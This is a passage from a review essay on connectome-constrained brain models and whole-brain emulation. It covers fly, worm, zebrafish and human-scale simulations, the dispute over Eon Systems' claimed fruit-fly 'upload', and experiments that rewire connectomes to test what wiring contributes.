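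The results depend heavily on which synapses are set to excite and which to inhibit. If glutamate is set to excite instead of inhibit, the model no longer predicts that bitter or Ir94e neurons suppress feeding, and its false positives in the screen rise from 1 to 16 per cent. The exact strength of a synapse matters less. With the sensory input adjusted to compensate, raising W by 30 per cent reduced overall accuracy from 91 to 88 per cent, and lowering it by 30 per cent reduced accuracy to 85 per cent. Randomly shuffling the connection weights, however, abolished the response to sugar in 99 of 100 simulations.

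The model is good evidence that wiring and transmitter signs are enough to trace short, direct pathways from a sense to a muscle. It would be a poor candidate for an emulation even under the low "minimal" standard, because it treats every neuron as the same kind of cell apart from the sign of its output. It also has no internal state, such as hunger, so the team assumes the fly is ready to eat.

### What training adds

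Flies detect motion using differences in timing, so motion vision is a harder test for a model in which all neurons react at the same speed. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the motion pathways of one eye with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They combined two partial maps of the optic lobe into a standard pattern of connections and repeated it across 721 columns.

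Most of these neurons don't spike, so the model gives each one a continuously varying voltage:

τ dV_i/dt = −V_i + V_rest + e_i + Σ_j α σ N f(V_j)

N is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, and σ is their sign. Both came from biological data and stayed fixed. The function f converts the sending neuron's voltage into its output, which is zero when the voltage is negative, and e_i is the light reaching neuron i if it is a photoreceptor. The unknowns are τ, which sets how fast a neuron reacts, V_rest, its resting voltage, and α, the strength of a single synapse.

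Neurons of the same type share the same values. The team split one very large cell type into two parts, so the model has 65 reaction speeds, 65 resting levels and 604 synapse strengths, one for each pair of types that connect. That makes 734 unknowns in total. A network of the same size with no wiring data and no shared values would have more than 2 billion.

The team found the 734 values by training the model to estimate how each part of the picture was moving in 23 sequences from *Sintel*, an animated film. A small second network converted the neurons' activity into that estimate. It received activity from only one instant at a time, so it couldn't compare frames, and the model of the fly's circuit had to detect the motion. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusted the 734 values slightly to reduce the error, as in ordinary deep learning. The team never trained the model on recordings from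 flies.

They could therefore use recordings as an independent test, and compared the trained models with the results of 26 earlier studies. They trained 50 models and focused on the ten that estimated motion best. Some visual neurons respond mainly when light increases and others when it decreases. Biologists know the preference of 32 of the cell types, and the typical prediction across the models was right for all 32. The best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that two families of neurons, T4 and T5, detect motion, with T4 responding to moving bright edges and T5 to moving dark ones.

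In the model, T4 detects motion through a difference in the timing of its inputs. It receives fast excitation from the centre of its field of view and slower inhibition from one side. An edge moving from the centre towards that side excites the cell before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving the other way triggers the inhibition first, so the two signals arrive together and largely cancel. A connectome shows where these inputs attach, but not that one is slower than the other.

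Lappalainen and colleagues checked this by removing training and parts of the wiring data in turn. Untrained models with the full wiring and random values for the unknowns still correctly predicted which cells prefer light and which prefer dark, but they were poor at predicting which cells detect motion and in which direction. Trained models that had only a list of which cell types connect learned the task but predicted the activity of real neurons badly. For this circuit, the wiring and its signs are enough to determine which cells respond to light and which to dark, but motion detection also needs the right speeds and strengths.

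Wiring and training together don't fully determine how neurons behave. The 50 models all had the same connectome, but they fell into three groups according to how one subtype of T4 responded to motion. In one group it preferred upward motion, as it does in flies, in another it preferred downward motion, and in the third it didn't detect direction at all. Their average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the correct group was best by less than half a per cent. A recording from that subtype would identify the correct group and also show how two of its input cells behave. A few well-chosen recordings may therefore be very useful to someone who already has a good wiring map.

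Sparse wiring probably helped. In a separate test, the team built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to recover the networks' internal activity knowing only the task and which units were connected. When each network had 10 per cent of its possible connections, the typical correlation between the real and recovered activity was 0.85. At 80 per cent, it fell to 0.38. When the team also had noisy estimates of connection strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density. This is a reason to measure synapse strength better, especially in densely connected tissue.

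The method needs a clearly defined task, a limit that Shiu and colleagues point out when comparing it with their own. Researchers know what a motion-detecting circuit does and can score a model of it against a film. For much of the brain, they don't know what the circuit is for, or couldn't express its purpose as a score.

### Predicting the activity of a zebrafish brain

Both fly models rely on recordings from flies other than those mapped. The larval zebrafish allows a stricter test because the recording and the wiring map can come from the same animal. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) released the recording from one such fish as a public competition to forecast brain activity.

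For two hours, researchers held the six-day-old fish's head still and projected moving patterns around it while a microscope recorded calcium signals from 71,721 probable neurons. Electrical signals from the tail showed how hard the fish was trying to swim, and the patterns moved to match. The recording covers nine visual conditions, including flashes, rotating patterns and darkness.

A forecasting model receives either the last 4 readings (about four seconds) or the last 256 (about four minutes), and must predict every neuron's activity for the next 32 readings, or about half a minute. The score at each step is the mean absolute error:

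error = (1/N) × Σ_n |predicted activity of neuron n − recorded activity of neuron n|

where N is the number of neurons. The team averages this over many starting points in a part of the recording that the model never saw in training. They also kept one of the nine visual conditions out of training entirely.

The researchers compared several forecasting methods with two simple baselines. One baseline predicts each neuron's recent average activity, and the other predicts its average response at the same point in earlier showings of the stimulus. The forecasting methods generally did better, but by a modest margin. With four seconds of history, only 53 of 120 runs beat the stimulus baseline when forecasting half a minute ahead. A model that worked directly on the three-dimensional video was the best of those given a short history. With four minutes of history, most of the methods performed about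 equally well.

One of those equally good methods forecasts each neuron's activity using only that neuron's own past. Letting neurons influence each other's forecasts brought no clear improvement, even though neurons in a real brain do influence each other. Lueckmann and colleagues conclude that current methods may not be using information from other neurons well. This matters for emulation because a model with no interactions between neurons can score as well as models that have them, so a good score isn't evidence that a model works as the brain does. The team allows any kind of model to compete because its first aim is accuracy.

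The error measure can also favor unrealistic predictions. When the timing of a neuron's activity is uncertain, a model can reduce its average error by predicting a steady middling level, although no real neuron behaves that way. Lueckmann and colleagues suggest adding measures of whether the predicted activity looks realistic. The recording is also too slow, at one reading every 0.9 seconds, to test the timing of spikes.

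Nobody knows how well a perfect model would score on ZAPBench. Some error is unavoidable because brains are partly random and the recording misses influences such as smells and hormones. The mouse recordings described earlier included repeated video clips, which let researchers estimate the best achievable score. Without such an estimate for ZAPBench, nobody can apply the softer 2008 standard for emulation, which depends on knowing the brain's own noise.

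The most useful result will come when the wiring map of the same fish is ready and modellers can test whether adding it improves the forecasts. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests to also include behaviour in a simulated body and responses to stimulating chosen neurons. These tests would be much harder to pass with a model that lacks the right internal causes.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

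Modellers of mammalian brains have mostly started without a wiring map. The best-known attempt is the Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram began in Switzerland in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain in biological detail. The European Union later took up related goals in the Human Brain Project, which started in 2013 with a budget of roughly €1 billion over ten years (Schons, 2025, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*).

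In July 2014, a group of neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter objecting to the larger project's narrow focus and the way it was run. They threatened to boycott the project unless an independent review led to changes, and hundreds of researchers eventually signed the letter. The following year, the project reorganised its leadership and put more emphasis on building shared tools.

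The project mainly delivered those tools. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the project's aim as a digital infrastructure for neuroscience. It says that work on SpiNNaker, a computer designed for networks of spiking neurons, and NEST, a program that simulates such networks, has been useful for modelling both local circuits and networks of several brain regions. It also mentions The Virtual Brain, a set of software and data that researchers are testing in a large clinical trial on brain diseases.

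Neither project produced a working rodent or human brain. Blue Brain published a model of part of a rat's brain with 4.2 million neurons. Schons describes this as less than 10 per cent of the animal's total. By his own estimate, a rat has about three times as many neurons as a mouse, or some 210 million, so the model covers about 2 per cent. It has still been useful for research, including the test of inhibitory wiring described earlier. Schons concludes that Blue Brain produced useful tools and data but that several of its original goals "proved harder to reach than expected".

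The basic difficulty was missing data. Blue Brain began almost 20 years before the first complete wiring map of an adult fly's brain, and nobody has yet made one of a whole rodent brain. Modellers therefore have to infer most of the connections from general rules about which types of cell tend to connect. The Allen Institute took the same approach in its 2020 model of mouse visual cortex, which has about 52,000 neurons. It estimated the connections from many separate experiments, then adjusted them until the simulated neurons fired much like those in living mice.

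### Simulations the size of a mouse cortex or a human brain

Larger computers have since made much larger models possible. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The simulation had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses and used 145,728 of Fugaku's computers. Each computer handled only about 62 neurons on average because each neuron was a detailed biophysical model.

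The human-scale simulation by Lu and colleagues, published in its final form in 2024, had 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses. It used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons like those in the fly model, which are simple enough that each of its 14,012 graphics processors could handle about 6 million of them. One second of brain time took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, and 118.8 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second. The often-quoted figure of 120 times slower than real time is the slowest case.

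The wiring came from scans of the paper's corresponding author. Magnetic resonance imaging divided his brain into 23,863 small blocks, and the team gave each block a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter. A second type of scan, which follows the movement of water along bundles of fibres, showed roughly how strongly the blocks connect. It can't show which way the signals travel. Within these limits, the model assigns individual connections at random. It gives most neurons outside the cerebellum 1,000 inputs, though a real one may have 10,000, and neurons in the cerebellum get 100. (Those figures imply about 24 trillion connections, exactly half the reported total. Perhaps the team counted each connection twice because it acts through two kinds of receptor.)

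The team set the synapse strengths using functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen, a slow and indirect sign of neural activity. They adjusted the model until its simulated blood signals followed the real ones, reaching an average correlation of 0.93 while the man was resting. But each simulated signal comes from a block of cortex containing, on average, more than 800,000 neurons, and a vast number of different firing patterns could produce the same signal. The team also made the adjustments on a smaller network of 200 million neurons, then drew the strengths for the full network at random from the resulting distributions.

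The 0.93 also measures fit, since the team compared the model with the same recording it was following. A second experiment, in which the man looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were, came closer to a prediction. The team fitted the model to the recorded signals in his primary visual area and let the activity spread from there. The average correlation was 0.53 across the brain and 0.35 in the brainstem. Lu and colleagues accept that fitting blood signals is weak evidence of the model's value for neuroscience. They also list what they left out, including the delays between neurons, many types of receptor and ion channel, and all learning.

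To check the software's accuracy, they embedded a small test network in the full simulation and ran the same network on an ordinary computer. The spikes occurred at identical times in both. This shows that the supercomputer solved the equations correctly, but not whether the equations describe the man's brain.

Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) write in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* that models of spiking neurons remain "necessarily underconstrained" even when they include the best available data on connections, so modellers have to explore the range of values that the data allow. A bigger model makes this problem worse unless the data grow with it, because each additional neuron adds more unknown values. Even models with identical wiring and nearly equal performance can make conflicting predictions, as models of the fly's motion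 circuit did about which direction a cell detects.

| Model | Neurons | Source of the wiring | What researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly motion pathways (Lappalainen and colleagues) | 45,669 | electron microscope maps of a few columns, repeated | responses of individual cell types in 26 studies |
| Mouse visual cortex (Allen Institute) | about 52,000 | statistics from many experiments | firing patterns in living mice |
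| Fly brain (Shiu and colleagues) | 127,400 | FlyWire's map of one brain | 164 results from experiments on flies |
| Human brain (Lu and colleagues) | 86 billion | MRI scans of one man | blood-oxygen signals from the same man |

A fly biologist can find a cell from the fly model in a living fly and test the model's predictions about it. This isn't possible with the human model, which has about 675,000 times as many neurons, because none of them corresponds to a particular neuron in the man's head. When Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models of all sizes on ten aspects of realism, no model did well on all ten.

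Computer scientists have continued to build larger simulations. In September 2026, Feng and colleagues reported one with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, run on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The number of synapses in the human brain is uncertain, and *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), an earlier paper from the project behind Lu and colleagues' model, puts it at a thousand trillion, ten times as many as in this simulation. Feng and colleagues' main advances are in computing, such as bundling the small messages between simulated neurons so that they don't clog the network.

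The model's connections were generated by a rule rather than measured, so the program can save memory by recalculating synapses when it needs them instead of storing them all. A measured connectome has no such rule, so the computer would have to store every synapse. At ten bytes each, 100 trillion synapses would fill about one petabyte, and the computers in this run have about ten petabytes of memory in total. They could probably hold a human connectome, but nobody has one yet.

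## Simulated worms and flies with bodies

A brain model on its own can predict that a feeding neuron will fire, but not whether the animal will reach the food. An embodied simulation connects the brain model to a simulated body and environment, so each movement changes the model's next sensory input. This makes the simulation more like a living animal but harder to judge, because a well-designed body can move convincingly with very little control from the brain model.

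### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to emulate, because it has only 302 neurons and biologists have had its connectome since 1986. OpenWorm, an international collaboration, began building a model of it more than a decade ago. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's aim as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. The project built its simulation engine from separate modules, so that modellers could change one part or add data without rebuilding the rest. A 2018 overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, describes how the project joined two of its main components. One, c302, builds networks of model neurons, and the other, Sibernetic, simulates the worm's soft body moving through a fluid or gel.

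BAAIWorm, a newer model that Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, reproduces the worm's locomotion in a simulated environment. *From small brains to smart machines*, a 2026 review, describes how this kind of model works. The neural model reproduces the neurons' shapes, their connections and how signals travel between them. The body model converts neural excitation into muscle contraction, and contraction into movement. The environment then supplies the next input.

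Locomotion is a narrow test, though, and a model can pass it without learning anything. A real worm also feeds, mates, flees and makes fairly complex decisions. Schons observes that no existing model combines plasticity, non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems, and this applies to the worm models too.

*Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (Boyden and Körding, 2025) argues that the existing data can't support a model of the whole worm. Besides the wiring, biologists have gene-expression profiles of all the worm's cells and recordings of how its neurons respond when an experimenter stimulates others. But these datasets are too small and come from different worms, so it is hard to relate a neuron's molecules and connections to its activity.

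They propose collecting all three kinds of data from each of many worms. While a worm is alive, researchers would use light to switch on neurons, singly or in groups, and record the response in all the others. Each measured effect of one neuron on another would become a piece of the model, much like a unit in an artificial neural network. After the worm's death, they would expand its body in a gel and map its synapses and molecules. With both datasets, they could try to work out how a neuron's molecules determine its electrical behaviour. To test the model, they would remove an ion channel from the simulated worm and check whether a real worm with the same genetic change behaves in the same way.

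The live recordings are the main reason to start with such a small animal, because laboratories can't divide a living brain into pieces and scan them in parallel. Even the worm would require a great many experiments, because its neurons form 90,902 ordered pairs. Randi and colleagues' experiment on the worm's head covered only about a quarter of them. Testing every pair may not be enough, because a neuron's response to two inputs at once can differ from the sum of its responses to each.

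### Two simulated fly bodies

Fly modellers can choose between two detailed bodies. One of them, NeuroMechFly v2, which Wang-Chen and colleagues published in 2024, has 87 joints and takes its shape from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The MuJoCo physics engine calculates the forces on each part and what happens when a foot touches the ground. This version also has simulated vision and smell.

In 2025, Vaxenburg and colleagues published the other body, flybody, which can fly as well as walk. They used reinforcement learning to train artificial neural networks to control it, adjusting the networks through trial and error to increase a reward. For walking, the standard controller receives 741 numbers at each time step, including joint angles, acceleration and contact with the ground. It sends back 59 commands for the legs, head, abdomen and sticky feet. Of the 741 numbers, 455 describe the path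 and orientation that the fly should follow. For flight, a built-in pattern generator supplies the basic wingbeat, and the network corrects it.

The networks in these controllers don't particularly resemble a fly's brain, yet the bodies walk realistically, and flybody also flies. So if someone later attaches a connectome to one of these bodies, realistic movement is weak evidence about the connectome.

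### Eon Systems' fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up that hopes to emulate human brains, attached a model built from a connectome to NeuroMechFly. In the company's video, a fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae, then walks on and eats. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука, Eon published a post about the "first multi-behaviour brain upload" on 7 March, another saying that it had uploaded a fruit fly on 8 March, and a technical explanation on 10 March. In the 8 March post, Eon Systems (2026) presented emulation as a way for people to keep up with superintelligent AI, since an uploaded person could think faster and would keep their own values.

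The technical explanation, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious. It describes the project as an integration of published parts. The brain is Shiu and colleagues' model from the previous section, and Shiu himself was on Eon's team. When the fly tastes food, one cycle of the simulation works as follows:

1. The fly's leg or proboscis touches something sugary, and the software activates the brain model's sugar-sensing neurons.
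2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and spikes spread through the connectome.
3. The software reads the activity of a few chosen neurons. The descending neuron oDN1 sets the forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 set the steering, and the motor neuron MN9 controls feeding.
4. Controllers turn these signals into movements of the joints, and the physics engine moves the body for 15 milliseconds. The fly's new position determines what it tastes in the next cycle.

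Grooming works in a similar way. Virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, which excite the descending neurons for grooming, and a controller then moves the front legs.

The brain and body exchange information about every 15 milliseconds of simulated time. In Shiu's published model, a spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach the next neuron, so a signal can cross at most eight synapses between exchanges. That is enough for a short pathway such as the one from taste to feeding. But a neuron firing 100 times a second produces only one or two spikes between exchanges, which gives a very rough measure of its activity. Eon acknowledges that this interval may be too long for some behaviours.

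### How much the connectome controls

In a living fly, circuits in the nerve cord turn a command to walk into steps. Eon's brain model has no nerve cord, so Eon coordinated the simulated legs with slightly modified NeuroMechFly controllers that had learned to walk by imitating real flies. The walking in Eon's video therefore depends on machine learning, although The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* contrasts Eon's approach with earlier projects that relied on machine learning instead of brain data.

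Eon compares its chosen neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. The comparison describes the method fairly, but it also shows why the video is weak evidence for the brain model, since a very simple program can operate a steering wheel and an accelerator.

The team also had to decide how strongly each stimulus should excite the sensory neurons, and how sharply the body should turn for a given amount of activity in the steering neurons. A connectome doesn't include either value, and Eon says these mappings were "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand". Doubling the steering value would make the fly turn more sharply without any change to its brain.

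Eon also simplifies by using only a handful of a fly's 1,316 descending neurons. The company cites Braun and colleagues (2024), who found that descending neurons that seem to command a behaviour do so partly by recruiting many others. Eon concludes that its fly almost certainly produces recognisable behaviour through a much simpler interface than a real fly uses.

The visual system has even less influence on what the fly does. The software feeds what the simulated eyes see into Lappalainen and colleagues' model of motion vision, then passes the predicted activity to the matching neurons in the brain model. Eon calls this activity somewhat "decorative". In the brain model alone, neurons that detect an approaching object activate the neurons for escape, but Eon had not yet given the body an escape behaviour.

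Eon lists most of the other omissions itself, including hormones, learning, internal states such as hunger, and the shapes and varied ion channels of real neurons. It also warns that the demonstration does not prove that wiring alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

### The dispute over "uploading"

The company's public claims were far stronger than those in its technical post. Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, called the fly "a real uploaded animal". Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder, said the video was "not an animation", according to Gizmodo. Wissner-Gross's statement is true in that a physics engine calculates the movements, but a viewer could easily assume that the brain model was moving the legs.

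Eon also quoted accuracy figures that have little to do with the video. Andregg wrote of "91% behavior accuracy", and according to Gizmodo, Eon claimed that the virtual neurons' firing matches a real brain's with 95 per cent accuracy. Both figures very probably come from Shiu and colleagues' tests of the brain model without a body. Neither measures how closely the virtual neurons' firing matches a living brain's, or how closely the embodied fly behaves like a real one.

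Some of the sharpest criticism came from the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes research on emulation. Its response, *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026), mainly argues that the body model can hide the brain model's failures. The body model can already balance, walk and groom, so it can turn even a noisy or badly timed signal into a plausible step. A random number generator or another animal's brain could therefore appear to produce fly behaviour. The surroundings make these failures even harder to see, because they may leave the fly with only one sensible thing to do at each moment.

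Carboncopies illustrates this with a diagram rather than an experiment, but the argument fits Eon's own account. A program with three rules (groom if dusty, eat if touching food, otherwise walk towards the taste) would probably produce a very similar video. To show that the connectome contributes more than these rules would, Eon would need to replace the brain model with such a program, or scramble the model's wiring, and compare the results. Eon's technical post reports no such test. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that two weeks after Eon's announcement, other researchers showed that a network based on a worm's connectome could control a simulated fly's body.

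Carboncopies also thinks success at a task is the wrong measure of an emulation. An AI system succeeds if it finds its way through a maze, whatever happens inside it, but an emulation should also reproduce the brain's internal activity, such as the signals a fly uses as a compass, and carry an individual's memories. Carboncopies still regards Eon's work as a clever integration and has invited the company to help develop shared tests.

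Robert Hart interviewed several scientists and philosophers for The Verge article *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). Shahab Bakhtiari, who leads a neuroscience and AI laboratory at the University of Montreal, said that the technical post came late and was still not enough to validate the claims. He expected code and enough detail for others to reproduce the work. Alexander Bates, who helped lead the mapping of the fly's brain and nerve cord, said that the virtual fly does not fly and that Eon should compare it with data from real flies on "clearly defined metrics".

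Aran Nayebi, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told Hart that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, because its model lacked details such as neurotransmitters and connection strengths. He is right about connection strengths, but the model makes some use of predicted neurotransmitters.

The philosophers objected to the word "uploaded". Jonathan Birch of the London School of Economics said nobody should speak of an "uploaded animal", because whole-brain emulation leaves out the rest of the animal. Tom McClelland of the University of Cambridge said Eon had at best uploaded some of the fly's mind. It is also unclear which fly Eon could have uploaded, because the wiring comes from one female, the body from a scan of another fly, and the visual system from a standard pattern that Lappalainen and colleagues assembled from two partial maps.

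Andregg stood by his claim when Hart first asked him, and added that he and his collaborators think the fly is "conscious in a limited sense". When Hart later presented him with the experts' criticisms, Andregg accepted that the fly "isn't a perfect replica" and said that Eon had never claimed it was. He also said that uploading comes in levels, and that nobody yet knows how much biological detail it requires.

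Andregg has a point about levels, since Sandberg and Bostrom also ranked degrees of success. But Eon's brain model has no activity until something stimulates it, so it arguably does not reach even their lowest level for a working model, which requires recognisable brain activity. If any model built partly from a connectome counts as a partial upload, the 2024 brain model was already one before it had a body.

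Hart also reports that Eon wants to build a full emulation of a mouse brain within two years, or by about March 2028. This looks very unlikely because the company would first need a complete mouse connectome, and even on E11 Bio's ambitious schedule, the first one would not be finished until the end of 2029.

### A trained network with the fly brain's wiring

A group at Tsinghua University gave the wiring more to do by training a network around it. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, built a controller for flybody whose internal connections follow FlyWire's map. They call it FlyGM. Each neuron v has a state made up of 32 numbers, which the network updates in two steps:

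M_t = W H_t

H_{t+1}[v] = f(M_t[v], η_v)

H_t contains the states of all the neurons at time t. W contains the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, with a minus sign for inhibitory synapses, and doesn't change during training. The first step gives each neuron a weighted sum of the states of the neurons that connect to it. In the second step, f is a small artificial network that all the neurons share, and η_v is a set of trained numbers that gives neuron v its own properties.

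The input and output are less like a fly's. A trained network compresses everything the body senses into 32 numbers and sends the same 32 to every sensory neuron, so a smell neuron receives the same information as a touch neuron. Another trained network combines the states of the brain's output neurons into commands for the body.

Jin and colleagues first trained FlyGM to copy flybody's existing controllers, then improved it by reinforcement learning. They tested it on four tasks:

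- starting to walk from rest, where irregular steps became coordinated within about 80 milliseconds;
- walking straight at 3 centimetres a second, with the legs alternating in two groups of three, as in real flies;
- turning left at 10 radians a second, or about one and a half full turns;
- flying straight at 20 centimetres a second, where the network adjusted the built-in wingbeat.

They trained three other networks the same way for comparison. In the rewired network, they shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs. The random network kept only the total numbers of neurons and connections. The third was an ordinary layered network with more adjustable numbers than FlyGM. The table gives each network's average error in the body's direction, in degrees.

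| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning at 4 rad/s | Turning at 7 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyGM | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Rewired | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

The real wiring gave the smallest error in every condition, and FlyGM also learned faster from the existing controllers. Jin and colleagues write that its advantage grows as the task gets harder. Its advantage over the rewired network does grow in absolute terms, from about 3 degrees in slow straight walking to about 5 degrees in the sharpest turn, but it hardly changes in proportion, because FlyGM's error is between 28 and 39 per cent lower throughout.

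In the main comparison, the networks differed in more than their pattern of connections. FlyGM used real synapse counts and signs, whereas every connection in the rewired and random networks had the same strength. Jin and colleagues partly address this flaw by reporting that FlyGM still beat all three alternatives when they removed the counts and signs. The pattern of connections therefore seems to help with learning to control a body.

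FlyGM may not walk the way a fly does. FlyWire's map has no nerve cord, so the trained output network has to replace the circuits that coordinate a real fly's legs. Jin and colleagues also treat glutamate as excitatory, while fly researchers usually treat it as inhibitory. The same change made Shiu and colleagues' model much worse at predicting feeding. FlyGM performs well despite this, probably because training can compensate for connections with the wrong sign. Such compensation helps control a simulated fly, but it makes FlyGM a poor guide to what individual neurons do in a real one.

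### Simulations that include the nerve cord

Newer maps of the fly's whole central nervous system let modellers include the nerve cord. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) uses the map by Bates and colleagues but does not train the network, whereas Jin and colleagues did. According to its subtitle, *The cyborg fly* (2026) finds that "reflexes survive engineered actuators" but "coordination needs stand-ins". This suggests coordinated movement still depends on parts engineers supply. Both are recent preprints, so other groups have had little time to check them.

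Hobbyists quickly began using the map of the male fly after its release on 3 September 2026. *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, was using it to control a fly in the video game Minecraft by the next day. Others connected it to bitcoin trading and a parking car. Each programmer had to add a model of how neurons fire and decide what their activity should control, although some coverage described the map itself as a simulated brain. *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (Gil, 2026) describes a version of Super Mario 64 in which the character jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls. Its programmer said that an AI model had written all the code.

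The most interesting of these projects includes a form of learning, which Eon's fly lacks. Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, connected the map to the shooting game Doom. PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* reports that each frame becomes 3,335 brightness signals and 811 colour signals for the model's photoreceptors. When the player's character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons. This changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections to a neuron in the mushroom body, where flies learn about smells. Wormuth says there is no evidence yet that the model learns to survive longer, and that an earlier version failed tests of whether it could learn a conditioned reflex.

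## Experiments that scramble or swap the wiring

To find out what the wiring contributes to a simulation, researchers replace it, leave the rest of the simulation alone and measure what changes. A video of a simulated fly walking can't show this, because almost any large network might have worked in place of the connectome.

The usual replacement is a rewired network. A program picks two connections, say from neuron A to B and from C to D, and exchanges their targets, so that A connects to D and C to B. After many exchanges, each neuron has as many inputs and outputs as before but mostly different partners. If the rewired network behaves like the real one, the behaviour doesn't depend on exactly which neurons connect. A completely random network is a much weaker control, because it also lacks a brain's mixture of sparsely and densely connected neurons. Stricter controls exchange targets only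 within a group, such as one cell type or the circuits for one leg, to test whether the finer pattern matters.

### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) replaced the nervous system of a simulated fly with a model of the worm's, even though worms have no legs. An artificial neural network connected the worm model to the fly's body. Reinforcement learning adjusted this network until the legs reproduced movements recorded from real flies, while the worm's connections stayed fixed. The simulated fly walked realistically.

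The team was targeting more than the Eon demonstration. According to The Transmitter, they started work in December 2025, about three months before Eon's announcement, and Brunton had already reviewed several grant applications for similar projects.

eLife published the preprint with an assessment that calls it "valuable" and three public reviews, but the team has not yet revised it. In the reviews of *The digital sphinx*, one reviewer objects that the team never ran a random network or a shuffled connectome in the worm's place. Brunton and colleagues had written that a randomly connected network would do equally well, since all the learning happens in the interface, but they didn't test this. Another reviewer points out that worms also move rhythmically, so the interface might have used real rhythm-producing circuits. The stepping legs sent cyclic signals back into the worm model, which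 could explain its rhythm without any such circuits, but only the missing control would settle the matter.

The experiment still shows that a fly body with a trained interface can walk without a fly's connectome. The connectome may nevertheless be useful in other trained models. FlyGM, the trained fly controller described in the previous section, also walked with rewired connections, but less accurately.

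### Whether real wiring helps a network learn

Four other 2026 preprints, none peer reviewed, compare fly connectomes with rewired versions. One of them, *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026), tests whether the real wiring speeds up learning. Dhiman trained Lappalainen and colleagues' model of fly motion vision to report the direction of a moving edge.

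When Dhiman started both networks from the same untrained values, their average errors differed by only 0.002, slightly in the random network's favour. The fly's wiring had seemed to have a large advantage in an earlier comparison, with an average error of 0.514 after five training steps, compared with 0.698 for the random network. But both networks had started from values already trained on the real wiring, which was unfair to the random one. With untrained starting values, the real network was still a little less active, but that difference also disappeared when he compared it with networks that kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs.

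This is a useful warning about unfair comparisons, but weak evidence that wiring doesn't help. Training lasted at most ten steps. If the error is averaged over the two coordinates of the direction, as is common, a network that always answered zero would have an error of 0.5, so these networks had probably learned almost nothing. The rewiring was also light, with 250,000 exchanges among about 1.5 million connections, so at least two-thirds of the connections kept their original targets.

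### Rhythm and coordination in the legs

The most careful test of walking uses no training. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated the leg circuits from two connectomes. They used 10,173 neurons from MaleCNS, Berg and colleagues' map of a male's brain and nerve cord, and 10,440 from MANC, a map of another male's nerve cord. The only steady input went to a pair of descending neurons called DNg100, which make a fly walk forward. The researchers read the output directly from motor neurons, with no trained interface, body or sensory feedback.

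Each neuron has a firing rate r that changes according to

τ dr/dt = −r + [tanh(g(W_E + βW_I)r + I + ξ)]₊

W_E and W_I contain the synapse counts from excitatory and inhibitory neurons, with a minus sign for inhibition. I is the input to DNg100, ξ is a little random noise, and the time constant τ is 20 milliseconds. The final bracket replaces negative values with zero. Only the overall gain g, the strength of inhibition β and the strength of the input were adjustable, and each applied to the whole network. For each network, real or rewired, the team tried 132 combinations of these three values and kept the one that gave the best coordination, so a rewired network couldn't do worse than the real one just because its settings suited a different network.

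To measure coordination, the team grouped the motor neurons into 20 opposing pairs of pools, one pool that extends a joint and one that flexes it. In a walking fly, the two should take turns. The antagonist score is

S = (1/20) × Σ_p G_p × (−ρ_p)

where ρ_p is the correlation between the activity of the two pools in pair p. Perfect alternation gives a correlation of −1 and adds 1 to the sum, while pools that rise and fall together subtract from it. G_p is 1 if both pools vary enough to judge and 0 if they don't, so inactive pairs count as zero.

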